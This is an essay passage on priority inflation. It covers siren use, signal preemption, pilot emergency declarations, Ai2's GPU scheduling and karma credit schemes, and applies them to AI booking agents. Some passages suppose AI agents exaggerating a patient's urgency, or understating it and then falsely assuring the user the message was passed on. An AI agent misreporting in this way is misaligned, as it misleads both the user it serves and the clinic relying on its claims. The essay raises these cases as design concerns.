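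In 1997, Salt Lake City's fire department reviewed 9,608 calls in a middling category named BRAVO and found that fewer than 1 percent ended with a siren trip to hospital. From January 1998, crews drove to all BRAVO calls without sirens, which cut total siren responses by about 48 percent. Clawson, who was the department's medical director in the 1980s, writes that the city reported no internal problems or complaints in the first few years. That is rather weak evidence of safety, since a patient who waited half a minute longer would be unlikely to know to complain.

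Jarvis and colleagues tested a more systematic version in a suburban ambulance system. They worked out how often each type of call led to a time-critical treatment, and used sirens only for types above a set threshold. They compared about 14,000 responses before the change with about 14,000 in the six months after it. Siren use fell from 56.2 to 27.6 percent, while the median response time rose only from 8.3 to 8.4 minutes. "Accuracy" rose from 48.8 to 75.1 percent.

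If accuracy means, as it usually does, the share of responses where the use of the siren matched the need, we can work out from these percentages what happened to each group of patients. The table gives the results per 10,000 responses.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Siren, critical treatment given | 595 | 515 |
| Siren, no critical treatment | 5,025 | 2,245 |
| No siren, critical treatment given | 95 | 245 |
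| No siren, no critical treatment | 4,285 | 6,995 |

The siren became a better sign of need after the change, as the share of siren trips that led to a critical treatment rose from 11 to 19 percent. But the number of patients who got a critical treatment without a siren also rose, from 95 to 245. The system avoided roughly 19 unnecessary siren trips for each additional patient it missed, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how *V* compares with *R*.

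The case for the change depends on delays to patients as well as on crashes. Making 2,860 fewer siren trips per 10,000 responses would prevent about 0.07 crashes, based on the adjusted crash odds from the national data. Counting four collisions between other vehicles for each of those crashes brings the total to about one crash prevented per 30,000 responses. Over the same 30,000 responses, about 450 more patients who needed critical treatment would wait a little longer for it. Most of them might be no worse off, since many treatments work just as well a minute later, but Jarvis and colleagues compared siren use, accuracy and response times, not patient outcomes.

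Other evidence on patients is reassuring but thin. Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues report that some agencies have cut siren use to between 20 and 33 percent of medical calls without discernible harm. A reader commenting on an ACEP Now article cited a Danish audit of 94,488 calls that dispatchers had classed as non-urgent. Of those patients, 152 died the same day, and 18 of the deaths, or about one in 5,000 calls, were potentially preventable. Dispatchers had used the protocol incorrectly in 13 of the 18 cases, so better questions might have saved more of these patients than more use of sirens would.

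### Devices that turn traffic lights green

Even with its siren on, an ambulance can meet cross traffic, and ambulances crash at intersections more often than other vehicles of their size. Many cities therefore fit traffic signals with receivers that turn the light green for an approaching emergency vehicle, a system called signal preemption. In older optical systems, the receiver responds to a lamp on the vehicle that flashes in a set pattern.

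A driver at a junction can see whether a vehicle is an ambulance, but early receivers detected only the flashes of its lamp. In the early 2000s, sellers began offering compatible transmitters to private drivers over the internet. A commuter who bought one could get a green light meant for a licensed ambulance, usually without anybody noticing.

In August 2005, Congress made this a federal offence. Section 39 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code applies to any device that "can change or alter a traffic signal's phase time or sequence". Someone who knowingly sells one to a "nonqualifying user" faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. A nonqualifying user who uses one without authorisation faces a fine, up to six months in prison, or both. The heavier penalty for sellers makes sense, since one seller can supply thousands of drivers and is easier to find than any of them. The section doesn't mention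 possession, so a driver who has a transmitter but never uses it commits no offence under it.

A nonqualifying user is someone who uses a transmitter while "not acting on behalf of a public agency or private corporation authorized by law" to provide certain services for a government body. These services include fire protection, policing and emergency medicine, as well as public transport and road maintenance. People who use a transmitter for teaching are also exempt.

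The definition depends only on the user's role. A bus driver running two minutes late can qualify, but a father driving his unconscious daughter to hospital cannot. An ambulance crew on duty qualifies whether or not its patient is dying. Congress could hardly have based the definition on need, because neither the receiver nor a police officer who later found the transmitter could have checked how urgent a trip was.

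Newer systems let the traffic signal check a vehicle's role. In these connected-vehicle systems, vehicles and signals exchange digital messages by radio. A vehicle requesting a green light digitally signs its request and attaches a certificate from a trusted authority that identifies the type of vehicle. The signal's computer confirms that the signature is genuine, that nobody has altered the message, and that this type of vehicle may ask for priority. If someone steals a certificate, the authority can cancel it.

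This prevents what the commuter with the transmitter did, as long as the authority keeps its certificates from unauthorized users. But a crew's request for a green light carries a valid signature whether the crew is transporting a dying patient or driving to lunch. Even if the request includes how urgent the trip is, the signature proves only that this vehicle sent it.

### Proving who is asking and proving the need

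An AI agent could similarly sign its messages, so that a clinic knows which company runs the agent and which patient it acts for. That would stop one patient from posing as ten and let the clinic keep track of who had misled it before. If the signature also identified the language model, the clinic could allow for how much that model tends to exaggerate, but it still wouldn't know how urgent this patient's case was.

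Right of way for ambulances works without proof of need partly because there are so few ambulances. Even if crews used the siren on every trip, most drivers would seldom have to pull over. A credential for booking agents would be far less selective, because every patient could have an agent and every agent could hold a valid certificate. If all of them could claim urgency, the claim would not help the clinic decide whom to book first.

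The ambulance system also has a dispatcher between the person who wants help and the ambulance. The dispatcher gains nothing when one patient arrives sooner than another, and follows a protocol that a medical director can review. An agent, however, works for the patient who benefits from its claim of urgency. A certificate that names the agent's principal does not reduce this conflict of interest. A triage nurse employed by the clinic might reduce it by asking every patient the same questions, but she would still have to rely on the answers, as dispatchers do, and an agent could be giving them.

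A signed referral from a doctor who has examined the patient would be better evidence, because it shows who is vouching for the claim and gives a reason to believe it. But a patient trying to get an appointment often hasn't seen a doctor yet.

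## Aircraft emergencies: priority granted at once and explained later

A pilot with a failing engine can't prove it to anyone on the ground, and air traffic controllers don't ask for proof. They normally handle aircraft first come, first served, but they give priority to a pilot who declares an emergency, and the authorities can ask for an explanation after the landing.

### What a pilot has to say

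US controllers follow a handbook from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. Under its *Chapter 10. Emergencies*, a pilot in distress, such as one with a fire on board, should say "Mayday", preferably three times. A pilot with a serious problem that is not yet an immediate danger has an urgency condition and should say "Pan-Pan". If a pilot says neither but the controller believes there is an emergency, the controller must treat it as one.

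Declaring "minimum fuel" is weaker than declaring an emergency. It means that the aircraft can't accept undue delay once it reaches its destination, and the FAA's *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* states that it doesn't imply a need for priority. A pilot who needs priority to land safely should declare an emergency and report the remaining fuel in minutes, which is less open to interpretation than a word like "urgent".

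No regulation specifies exactly when pilots should declare minimum fuel or an emergency. According to the FAA's *Comparison of Minimum Fuel, Emergency Fuel and Reserve Fuel* (2008), airlines typically advise pilots to declare minimum fuel when any further delay would use part of the reserve, and an emergency when they need to fly directly to the airport.

Air ambulances get priority when the pilot says "MEDEVAC" before the aircraft's call sign on the radio. Writing the word in the flight plan isn't enough, according to the FAA's *Operational Priority for MEDEVAC Flights* (2020), which the agency issued because medical pilots were unsure how to get priority. The pilot has to make the claim aloud on each flight. A clinic could similarly ignore a permanent "urgent" setting in a patient's profile and ask for a new statement of urgency with each booking.

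### What a pilot may have to explain

Two US regulations cover what pilots must report after an emergency. Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, lets a pilot break the general flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but the pilot must then send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. Section 91.123(d), part of *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, applies to a pilot who broke no rule but received priority in an emergency. That pilot must send a detailed report to the manager of the air traffic control facility within 48 hours if the facility asks.

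The FAA excuses pilots who break a rule in an emergency unless they caused the emergency themselves, according to *Reporting Points*, a column by the aviation lawyer Kathy Yodice for the pilots' association AOPA. A pilot who took off with too little fuel therefore has a reason not to declare an emergency even when the danger is real.

### When a false claim pays

Let *G* be what a claimant gains from a false claim, *d* the chance that someone detects it, and *F* the penalty. A claimant who cares only about the outcome will lie when:

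*G* > *d* × *F*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a false emergency saves an airline $2,000 in fuel and delays. Inspectors review one declaration in five and recognise a quarter of the false ones they review, so the chance of detection, *d*, is 5 percent. If the penalty is $10,000, the airline would pay an average of $500 per false claim and still gain $1,500. To deter the lie, the authorities would have to raise the penalty to $40,000 or *d* to 20 percent.

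A clinic can't fine anyone $40,000, but it might at most take back the appointment. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study this situation, where several people compete for a prize and the winner can lose only part of it for lying. If the prize goes to whoever makes the strongest claim, people with weak claims have almost no chance unless they exaggerate, so priority inflation sets in despite the penalty and the winner is effectively random.

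To keep people honest, the rule must give someone with a weak claim at least 1 − *c* times the chance of someone with the strongest claim, where *c* is the share of the prize that a liar can expect to lose. If a clinic detects 5 percent of false claims and its only penalty is taking back the appointment, *c* is 0.05. Patients who say they can wait would then need at least 95 percent as good a chance of the early appointment as patients who say they can't, so claiming urgency would barely improve a patient's chances. The upgrading policy for honour systems works the same way, with the discomfort of lying in place of the expected penalty.

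Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, calculate how many claims someone has to check. Their main example is a home exam where students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them. If people get *m* without making a claim, and *F* includes the loss of the gain itself, the share of claims to check is:

(*G* − *m*)/*F*

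With a gain of $2,000, a total loss of $40,000 and nothing for people who make no claim, 5 percent of claims need a check, as before. If liars lose only what they gained, *F* equals *G* and every claim needs a check. If, in that case, people already get half of *G* without making a claim, checking half the claims is enough. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) makes a similar point about dividing a limited supply, that it takes fewer audits to keep people honest when a high claim adds less to someone's share. These results assume that a check always reveals the truth.

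### Fuel declarations at Newark

In practice, reviews can be patchy. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2008) reported in a letter to a senator that pilots flying into Newark declared minimum fuel or a fuel emergency 151 times in 2007, up from 44 in 2005. Most of these were minimum-fuel declarations, which rose from 38 to 134. In 2006, an FAA inspector had worried that Continental Airlines was using fuel declarations as a "flight planning tool" to reach Newark without diverting to another airport. Yet the FAA's local office investigated only 3 of 16 fuel emergencies in 2007, and FAA inspectors did not investigate 11 of 12 reports from controllers.

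The rise in fuel declarations looks like priority inflation, but the evidence is mixed. The Newark tower manager asked for better records in 2007, which may explain part of the rise. Continental made 64 percent of the declarations, but it also operated 70 percent of the flights. Strong headwinds and smaller aircraft on Atlantic routes gave pilots real reasons to worry about fuel.

The Inspector General's staff examined 20 of the Continental flights and found that they landed with an average of 64 minutes of fuel, and never with less than the required 45. Controllers may have brought the aircraft in sooner because of the declarations, so these figures don't prove that the pilots exaggerated. Controllers said they give priority when a pilot's fuel status is unclear, so pilots could gain priority even by using a label that officially earns none.

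### Avianca 52

Pilots also make the opposite mistake. On January 25, 1990, Avianca flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, approached New York in bad weather. Controllers made it circle three times on the way, for a total of 77 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed from radio and cockpit recordings in *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

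At 8:44 pm, a controller told the crew to expect another 20 minutes of circling. The first officer, who handled the radio, replied that he thought they needed "priority". He then said they could circle for only five more minutes and no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, their alternative airport. A second controller, who was already phoning the next facility, missed the remark about Boston and passed on only the five-minute limit.

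The controllers cleared the flight to Kennedy Airport within a minute of that remark and thought they had met the crew's request. The crew thought the controllers understood how little fuel was left. For the next half hour, the controllers handled the flight routinely and had it fly a full circle to make room for other traffic. At 9:09 pm, one of the crew said, "they are giving us priority."

The crew couldn't see the runway on their first approach and had to climb away. The captain told the first officer, "tell them we are in emergency." The first officer acknowledged the tower's instructions and added, "we'll try once again we're running out of fuel." The tower answered, "okay." When the captain asked whether he had told them, the first officer said he had.

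Two minutes later, a controller proposed taking the aircraft 15 miles out before turning it back and asked, "Is that fine with you and your fuel?" The first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much." The engines began to fail at 9:32, and the aircraft crashed on Long Island about two minutes later, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard. The first officer never used the word "emergency" on the radio, even after two engines had stopped.

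The NTSB blamed the crew for managing their fuel badly and for failing to report an emergency. It listed poor traffic management and the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as contributing factors. In its bulletins, Boeing told crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling", and an Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors left Boeing's training believing that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to controllers. One NTSB member, Christopher Hart, disagreed about the terminology, because "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and the crew hadn't used them.

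Investigators also asked whether pilots avoid the word "emergency" for fear of being cited for a violation or having to file a written report. FAA officials answered that they encourage pilots to declare emergencies and take no unwarranted action against those who do. Nothing in the recordings shows that this crew was afraid of paperwork, and the first officer seems to have believed he had already declared an emergency.

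### Why heavier penalties can silence true claims

Other pilots do hesitate for such reasons. AVweb's *Emergency*, which an aviation writer published after a B-17 bomber crashed in Connecticut, suggests ego, fear of enforcement and a polite wish not to inconvenience others. The writer once reported a rough engine near New York but didn't think to declare an emergency. The controller declared it for him and moved other traffic out of the way. Another AVweb article says that pilots worry about ending up on television or out of work, and recommends "minimum fuel" as a middle course. Even that can feel like admitting a violation, and one pilot asked the FAA when he could advise "minimum fuel" without breaking the rule on fuel reserves.

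The FAA's advice to pilots tries to overcome this reluctance. *Chapter 6. Emergency Procedures* (2015) says that pilots readily declare an emergency for a fire but are slower to report trouble that is still developing. It says they have at least an urgency condition as soon as they become doubtful about fuel, weather or their position, and warns, "Delay has caused accidents and cost lives." Pilots who follow this advice will sometimes declare an emergency that turns out to be nothing, so a reviewer who punished every such declaration would undermine the advice.

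The earlier arithmetic shows how that could happen. Let *B* be what an honest claimant gains by speaking up, and *h* the chance of a penalty by mistake. She keeps quiet when:

*B* < *h* × *F*

Suppose inspectors again review one declaration in five and wrongly reject 5 percent of the true ones they review. Then *h* is 1 percent, and a $40,000 penalty costs an honest pilot $400 on average. If landing early would spare her $3,000 in expected harm, she declares. If the authorities raise the penalty to $400,000 as a precaution, the average cost is $4,000 and she does not declare. The increase also does nothing to deter pilots who would gain $2,000 by lying, because the $40,000 penalty already deterred them.

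Pilots don't know these probabilities, either. One who thinks that every declaration leads to a review will expect the $40,000 penalty to cost her $2,000 on average instead of $400. A rare but severe penalty may therefore frighten cautious, honest people more than it frightens a liar who has worked out the odds. Better reviews catch more lies and punish fewer honest claimants, so they allow a lower penalty. (A budget of credits avoids the need to judge claims, but it charges for true ones too.)

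### A machine that says "Mayday"

Software already declares emergencies. Garmin's Emergency Autoland lands certain small aircraft when the pilot can't. A pilot or passenger can switch it on, or it can activate itself. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system broadcasts a Mayday, waits 25 seconds for controllers to move other traffic, and then announces "pilot incapacitation" and where it will land. It doesn't change its route when controllers tell it to.

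Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the two pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on. The automated calls gave pilot incapacitation as the reason for the emergency, but the operator later said that neither pilot was incapacitated, according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*.

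The OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) classes Autoland as an AI system, though it has little in common with an agent that books appointments. Autoland doesn't choose its words to persuade anyone, and it has no user who wants to land before other people. The pilots were also on board and could be held accountable for leaving it on.

### Reviewing an AI agent's claims

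If an agent's log contains both the user's request and the message to the clinic, a reviewer can quickly check afterward whether the agent changed "as soon as possible" to "she can't wait until Thursday". The NTSB did the same when it compared the captain's orders with the first officer's radio calls. However, a log can't show whether the user told the agent the truth, and the company that runs the agent may not want to share the log.

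Agents also make enough claims for statistical checks. Suppose one company's agents send a clinic 1,000 urgency claims, 100 of them false, and the clinic checks 50 at random. Each false claim has a 5 percent chance of being checked, but there is a more than 99 percent chance that the clinic will check at least one. A single false claim could be a mistake, and 50 checks give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but a company whose agents routinely exaggerate would still be much more likely to be noticed than a person who lies once.

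The clinic would still need someone to hold responsible. In aviation it is the pilot in command, who can lose their licence. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, and its user may not know what it said. Penalising the company behind the agent makes more sense when the agent exaggerated without being asked, because the company can change how all its agents behave. But the user should answer for a lie she told the agent.

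A company that is penalized for every false claim might simply stop its agents from using the word "urgent". The company loses little when its agent understates a patient's symptoms, whereas a pilot who understates an emergency shares the passengers' danger. An agent could also understate urgency without that pressure, by turning "I need to see someone today" into a polite request for an earlier slot. Like Avianca's first officer, it might then assure its user that it had passed the message on.

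Fixed terms and specific questions would help, as they do in aviation, and the agent could show its user the exact message before sending it. The clinic could also follow the controllers' rule and treat any message that describes an emergency as an emergency, whatever label the agent gave it. To find out how often agents understate urgency, the clinic would have to check some of the patients whose agents said they could wait, as well as those whose agents said they couldn't.

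## A research computing cluster where every job became high priority

Pilots rarely declare emergencies, so the authorities can investigate individual cases after the landing. On a shared computing cluster, every job can arrive with a priority label, and nobody has time to question each owner. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes open language models, relied on such labels until they stopped carrying any information. In Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026), Jeremy Tryba of its infrastructure team explained what had gone wrong.

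About 150 researchers at Ai2 share thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, in clusters of 88 to 1,024. At any moment, their outstanding requests total two to three times as many GPUs as the institute has.

### How a job got its GPUs

A scheduler is a program that decides which waiting job gets the next free machines. Ai2's old scheduler ran jobs in order of priority, so those labelled HIGH went first. Such a scheduler can also preempt a job, stopping it partway to free its GPUs for a more important one. Long training runs usually save their progress at intervals, so a preempted run loses the work since its last save and the time it takes to reload.

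Researchers at Ai2 could choose to protect their jobs from preemption. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could hold at once. Unprotected jobs could go over the limit when GPUs were idle, but the scheduler could take those GPUs back.

Users gave up nothing by labeling a job HIGH, so the label wasn't reliable evidence of the job's priority. It also didn't distinguish a job that someone needed by Friday from one that was important but less urgent. Ai2 reports that eventually 100 percent of scheduled jobs were HIGH, and jobs at lower priority levels got no GPU time.

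### Why the label spread to every job

When a scheduler always serves HIGH jobs first, priority inflation is hard to stop once it starts. Suppose researchers want 2.5 times as many GPUs as the cluster has. Once HIGH jobs make up 40 percent of that demand, they fill the cluster, and all other jobs wait for as long as new HIGH jobs keep coming. If demand is three times supply, this happens at 33 percent.

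An honest researcher whose job can wait a day would like to label it NORMAL, but then it won't run tomorrow either. The lone honest customer in a line with free priority was eventually served, but this researcher's job might never start. Even if she dislikes lying, she will probably relabel it HIGH, and that may no longer be a lie, since "HIGH" has come to mean "please run this".

By the same arithmetic, the 100 percent figure may overstate how many requests were labeled HIGH. If "scheduled" jobs are those that got machines, the figure reaches 100 percent as soon as HIGH jobs fill the cluster, when most requests could still carry lower labels. Ai2 does call this priority inflation, and researchers probably wouldn't have kept submitting jobs that never ran. But we can't tell from the figure how many of them exaggerated.

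Some users may have marked their jobs high priority without thinking about it. Ai2's public instructions for evaluating its models include a sample command that submits a batch of jobs at high priority. A researcher who copies the command and changes the model names claims urgency by accident. AI agents could spread the label in the same way, because an agent that writes its own job scripts is likely to start from examples like this one.

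### Other ways to keep labels in check

A scheduler can keep jobs from waiting indefinitely by raising their priority as they wait. Under *Job Scheduling*, the policy of Sigma2, Norway's national computing service, a job gains one priority point for every minute it waits and gets a reservation when it reaches 20,000 points. A job that started from zero would get there in about 14 days. People who label their jobs honestly can then expect a turn, although waits would keep growing if jobs always arrived faster than the cluster could run them.

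Under the University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*, only interactive jobs can preempt others, and they can preempt only general jobs. Preemption therefore depends on the kind of job instead of a label for its importance, and an interactive job normally has someone at a keyboard waiting for it.

Another approach is to attach a disadvantage to the higher labels. NVIDIA's *Scheduling* describes a system in which jobs marked LOW can borrow idle GPUs from other teams' pools, but jobs marked HIGH or NORMAL cannot. The scheduler can interrupt LOW jobs. People who admit they can wait are rewarded, much as they are under the upgrading policy for honour systems. But HIGH and NORMAL jobs follow the same rules for borrowing and interruption, so those rules give nobody a reason to choose NORMAL over HIGH.

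Researchers still design schedulers that accept users' priority labels without checking them. *Two-Layer Evolutionary Scheduling for Machine Learning Jobs in Multi-Cluster Environments* (2026) describes a job-ranking formula, found by evolutionary search, that multiplies two factors. One favours jobs that need few GPUs, the other favours jobs with little time left to run, and both favour jobs that have waited long and that users have marked as high priority. If every user chose the top priority, the ranking would depend only on GPU count, remaining time and waiting time.

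### Idle jobs and infinite loops

Some of Ai2's researchers also ran jobs that did nothing so that they could connect to the GPUs when they needed them, which Ai2 calls squatting. This was understandable, because someone hunting for a bug may need a machine for only five minutes at a time. Park's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's post, reports that one debugging job in ten waited two hours or more before the change.

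Priority based on the harm done by delay would nearly always put such short jobs first. Take a five-minute test and a five-day training run that need the same GPUs. Five days is 7,200 minutes, so the training run should go first only if each minute of delay does it at least 1,440 times as much harm as it does the test. When both jobs are labeled HIGH, the label doesn't help with this comparison. Squatting let individual researchers avoid the problem, but it took GPUs from everyone else, which presumably made waits longer and gave more people a reason to squat.

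The team limits did little to prevent this because they capped how many GPUs a team could protect at once, but not for how long. A team that left part of its limit unused got nothing for it later, so it might as well fill it with a parked job. On-call engineers also spent most of their ticket-response time negotiating with the owners of protected jobs running on machines that needed repair.

Measuring whether the GPUs are busy may not be enough, because users can inflate utilisation. Ai2 retells an anecdote from *Dominant Resource Fairness*, a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues, in which a search company gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee high utilisation. The company soon found that "users would sprinkle their code with infinite loops to artificially inflate utilization levels." Ghodsi's slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, give 80 percent as an example of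 the required level. They also describe another system with separate slots for two stages of data processing, "map" and "reduce", where users ran map work in the reduce slots.

The search company no longer had to trust what users said, but it measured how busy they kept the processors, and users could keep a processor busy whenever they liked with an infinite loop that achieved nothing. Departure times are more reliable for airport staff to go by, because the airline sets them and passengers can't change them. The 2011 paper proposed a rule for sharing several resources at once, such as processors and memory, under which users gain nothing by misstating how much of each they need. The rule doesn't deal with how urgently they need them.

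### Budgets of GPU time

Ai2 first tried to control more tightly how people set priorities, then gave important projects their own GPUs. This gave teams a reason to use their GPUs well, but research comes in bursts, so some GPUs stood idle while other teams waited. Runway's *No Idle GPUs* describes how the company, which makes video-generation models, handles this problem. Its teams keep their reserved GPUs, but jobs from a shared queue run on any that are idle and are preempted when the owners need them back.

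Ai2 decided to allocate shares of GPU time instead of GPUs, and managers set those shares before anyone submits a job. In Ai2's example, Program A gets 70 percent of a cluster's time, and Project A1 gets half of that. A1 is entitled to 35 percent of the cluster, however many jobs other projects have waiting. On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, that would be an average of 358 GPUs around the clock.

Park notes that Ai2's scheduler uses long-established algorithms to deliver these shares. A common method is to compare the time each group has used with the time it was entitled to, then serve the group furthest behind. The table applies this method to Ai2's example, with invented usage figures.

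| | Share in the budget | Share used so far | Used ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| – Project A1 | 35% | 40% | 1.14 |
| – Rest of Program A | 35% | 20% | 0.57 |
| Program B | 20% | 22% | 1.10 |
| Program C | 10% | 18% | 1.80 |

Program A is furthest behind, so it gets the next free GPUs, which go first to its projects other than A1. If those projects have nothing waiting, A1 gets the GPUs even though it has already had more than its share, because Program A as a whole is still behind. Without the hierarchy, the GPUs would go to Program B. The calculation doesn't use anything a job's owner says about the job.

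The third part of the new system is a time-slicing contract, which guarantees each job a minimum running time before the scheduler may preempt it (stop it to make room for another). Jobs that a team doesn't pay for from its budget can be preempted at any time. Some minimum is sensible, because a job that stops too early has wasted the time it took to load. *Making Sense of Job Preemption for Distributed Deep Learning Acceleration*, by Go, Shin and colleagues, found that preempting jobs after they had loaded but before they had started work made them take about 1.6 times as long to complete. The University of Chicago guarantees five minutes.

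Squatting now uses up the team's budget of GPU time. Suppose a team has 1 percent of the time on a 1,024-GPU cluster, or about 246 GPU-hours a day. If one member parks a job on eight GPUs for a day, it uses 192 of those hours. The old system spread the harm thinly over everyone waiting, but now most of it falls on a few colleagues, who can probably find out who did it. They have the most reason to object, like the person directly behind someone who cuts in line.

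### Results of a 30-day trial

Park reports that over 30 days at Ai2, teams received 98 percent of the GPU time they were due, and the worst-served of 15 team allocations received 90 percent. Nine in ten debugging jobs started within 30 seconds, down from two hours. Repairs that needed a person fell by 74 percent, because jobs now leave a faulty machine automatically once their guaranteed time is up.

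The cluster's occupancy, the share of available time assigned to some job, was 98 percent both before and after the change. A parked job counts as occupying its GPUs just as a real one does, so if researchers squatted less after the change, the cluster did more useful work at the same occupancy.

The shorter wait for debugging is the clearest improvement. Time-slicing may have contributed more to it than the budgets did, since a busy cluster usually has a job that has run past its guaranteed time and can be interrupted. But Ai2 replaced the whole system, so the before-and-after figures don't show how much each change contributed.

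Researchers find interactive sessions less convenient now that the scheduler protects them for at most eight hours. Ai2 is also still investigating long waits for large jobs. A job that needs 64 GPUs at once can't start if they become free eight at a time and small jobs keep taking them. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* describes a similar problem between two teams and proposes considering past use when sharing out spare capacity.

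All of these figures come from the operator, and 30 days gave researchers little time to find new tricks. A team that expects to lose any unused budget might run pointless jobs at the end of the period, repeating the problem of the infinite loop. The 98 percent delivery figure shows that the scheduler followed the budgets, but not that the budgets were right. Ai2 wanted its most valuable research to get GPUs more often, and it would have to judge the research to know whether that happened.

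### Where the argument about importance went

Managers now decide which work matters most when they set the budgets, so researchers no longer argue about it one job at a time. Ai2 compares the managers to investors. Nobody can forecast exactly which experiments will need GPUs in a few months, because that depends on the results of earlier ones, but managers can decide in advance which lines of research deserve the most support.

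A project leader who wants a bigger budget still has an incentive to oversell her project. But managers compare a limited number of projects, often led by people they know, and can take their time. The shares also have to add up to 100 percent, so giving one project more means giving another less. The HIGH label had no such limit, and every job could have it at once.

Within a project, the budget makes use of what only the researchers know about their jobs. Trivial and important jobs draw on the same allowance, so a researcher has a reason to rank her own jobs honestly, and she doesn't have to convince anybody. This doesn't work between projects. If Project A1 made a discovery and could use twice its share this week, while Program B's jobs could easily wait, the scheduler would still give Program B its share unless B held its jobs back or the managers reopened the budget. Letting teams save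 or trade credits would be another way to handle this.

### If AI agents submit the jobs

The claimants in Ai2's account were people, but budgets should carry over to AI agents better than most safeguards, because they don't depend on a reluctance to lie or on anyone detecting a false claim. If a researcher's ten agents all charge their jobs to the same project, its guaranteed share stays the same, whatever the agents say about urgency. But they could use up that share much faster than she would. An agent that tests every small change might also flood the debugging queue now that the wait is so short, so she would probably need to set a separate limit for each agent.

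Budgets also need an authority that can compare projects and enforce its decision. A company could divide an engineer's time for answering questions among its projects, so that one project's agents couldn't crowd out the others by calling every question urgent. Budgets are harder to set in a clinic, because nobody can predict in January how ill each patient will be in March, and a patient who has used up her share may still need urgent care.

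## Limited credits: making each claim use up a budget

A clinic can't predict how ill its patients will be, but it could let their budgets refill. In a karma scheme, everyone has a balance of credits that money can't buy. People spend credits to go first and earn them by letting others go first. Claiming urgency today leaves a person with fewer credits for later, and nobody has to judge whether the claim was true.

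### Bidding at an intersection

Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, designed such a scheme with self-driving cars in mind. Human drivers often let someone who seems to be in a hurry go first, but self-driving cars do so only if programmed to. Two cars also seldom meet twice, so the car that gives way is unlikely to get a turn from the same car later, whereas regulars in a waiting room can return each other's favours. With credits, a car that gives way now can go ahead of a different car later.

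Each car holds between 0 and 12 credits. When two cars reach an intersection together, each sends a bid no larger than its balance. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid to the other car, and a coin toss settles ties.

The table shows two drivers over six rounds, with invented figures. Each starts with 6 credits. Whoever waits loses 1 point on an ordinary day and 10 points on an urgent one.

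| Round | Who is urgent | Ana's bid | Ben's bid | Goes first | Ana's credits after | Ben's credits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 1 | 0 | Ana | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | Ben | 1 | 4 | Ben | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | Nobody | 1 | 0 | Ana | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | Ana | 5 | 1 | Ana | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | Nobody | 1 | 7 | Ben | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | Ben | 3 | 2 | Ana | 7 | 5 |

In round 5, Ben bid as if he were urgent, although he was in no hurry. That saved him 1 point but left him with only 2 credits for round 6, when he lost 10 points. If he had bid nothing in round 5, he would have entered round 6 with 10 credits against Ana's 2, so the limited budget penalized his false claim without anyone having to detect it.

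Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars, each urgent half the time, and computed how self-interested cars would bid. Their bids depended on *d*, which again measures how much the future matters compared with the present. With *d* at 0, urgent cars bid everything they had, which was inefficient but still better than tossing a coin. With *d* at 0.85, the total burden of delay, and how evenly the cars shared it, came very close to what a central controller achieved by always letting the more urgent car go first.

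Censi and colleagues also tried a rule that looks more honest, in which cars bid one credit when urgent and nothing otherwise. It was less efficient than letting cars with a *d* of 0.4 or more bid in their own interest, because the best bid depends on how many credits a car has as well as how urgent its trip is.

### Saving credits for urgent days

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) develops a more general model. Each player knows her own balance and her own urgency, which is what she loses if she doesn't win the round. Two players drawn at random from a large population submit sealed bids. The winner's payment can go to the loser, as in the 2019 scheme, or into a common pot shared among everyone.

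With a common pot, a player who has *k* credits, bids *b* and receives a share *r* of the pot will have *k* − *b* + *r* credits after a win and *k* + *r* after a loss. If *u* is her urgency, raising her bid is worthwhile when:

*u* × (increase in her chance of winning) > *d* × (later value of the extra credits she expects to pay)

Suppose that bidding 6 instead of 2 raises her chance of winning from 40 to 90 percent, and that the right-hand side is 2 points. When *u* is 1, the higher bid gains her only half a point, so she should bid 2 and save her credits. When *u* is 10, it gains her 5 points, so she should bid 6.

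Credits have no use outside the scheme, so their later value depends on how everyone else bids. In this model's equilibrium, the distribution of balances across players stays the same from round to round. Elokda and colleagues proved that at least one such equilibrium exists. They left open whether there is only one, and whether players would reach it by trial and error.

They computed an equilibrium for players whose urgency is usually 1 and occasionally 10, often with some warning, as when someone knows today that she must catch a flight tomorrow. Players bid sparingly on ordinary days, and those who were short of credits bid nothing once they had the warning. As a result, urgent players typically had more credits than others. The scheme was nearly as efficient as a planner who knew everyone's urgency, and it spread priority much more evenly.

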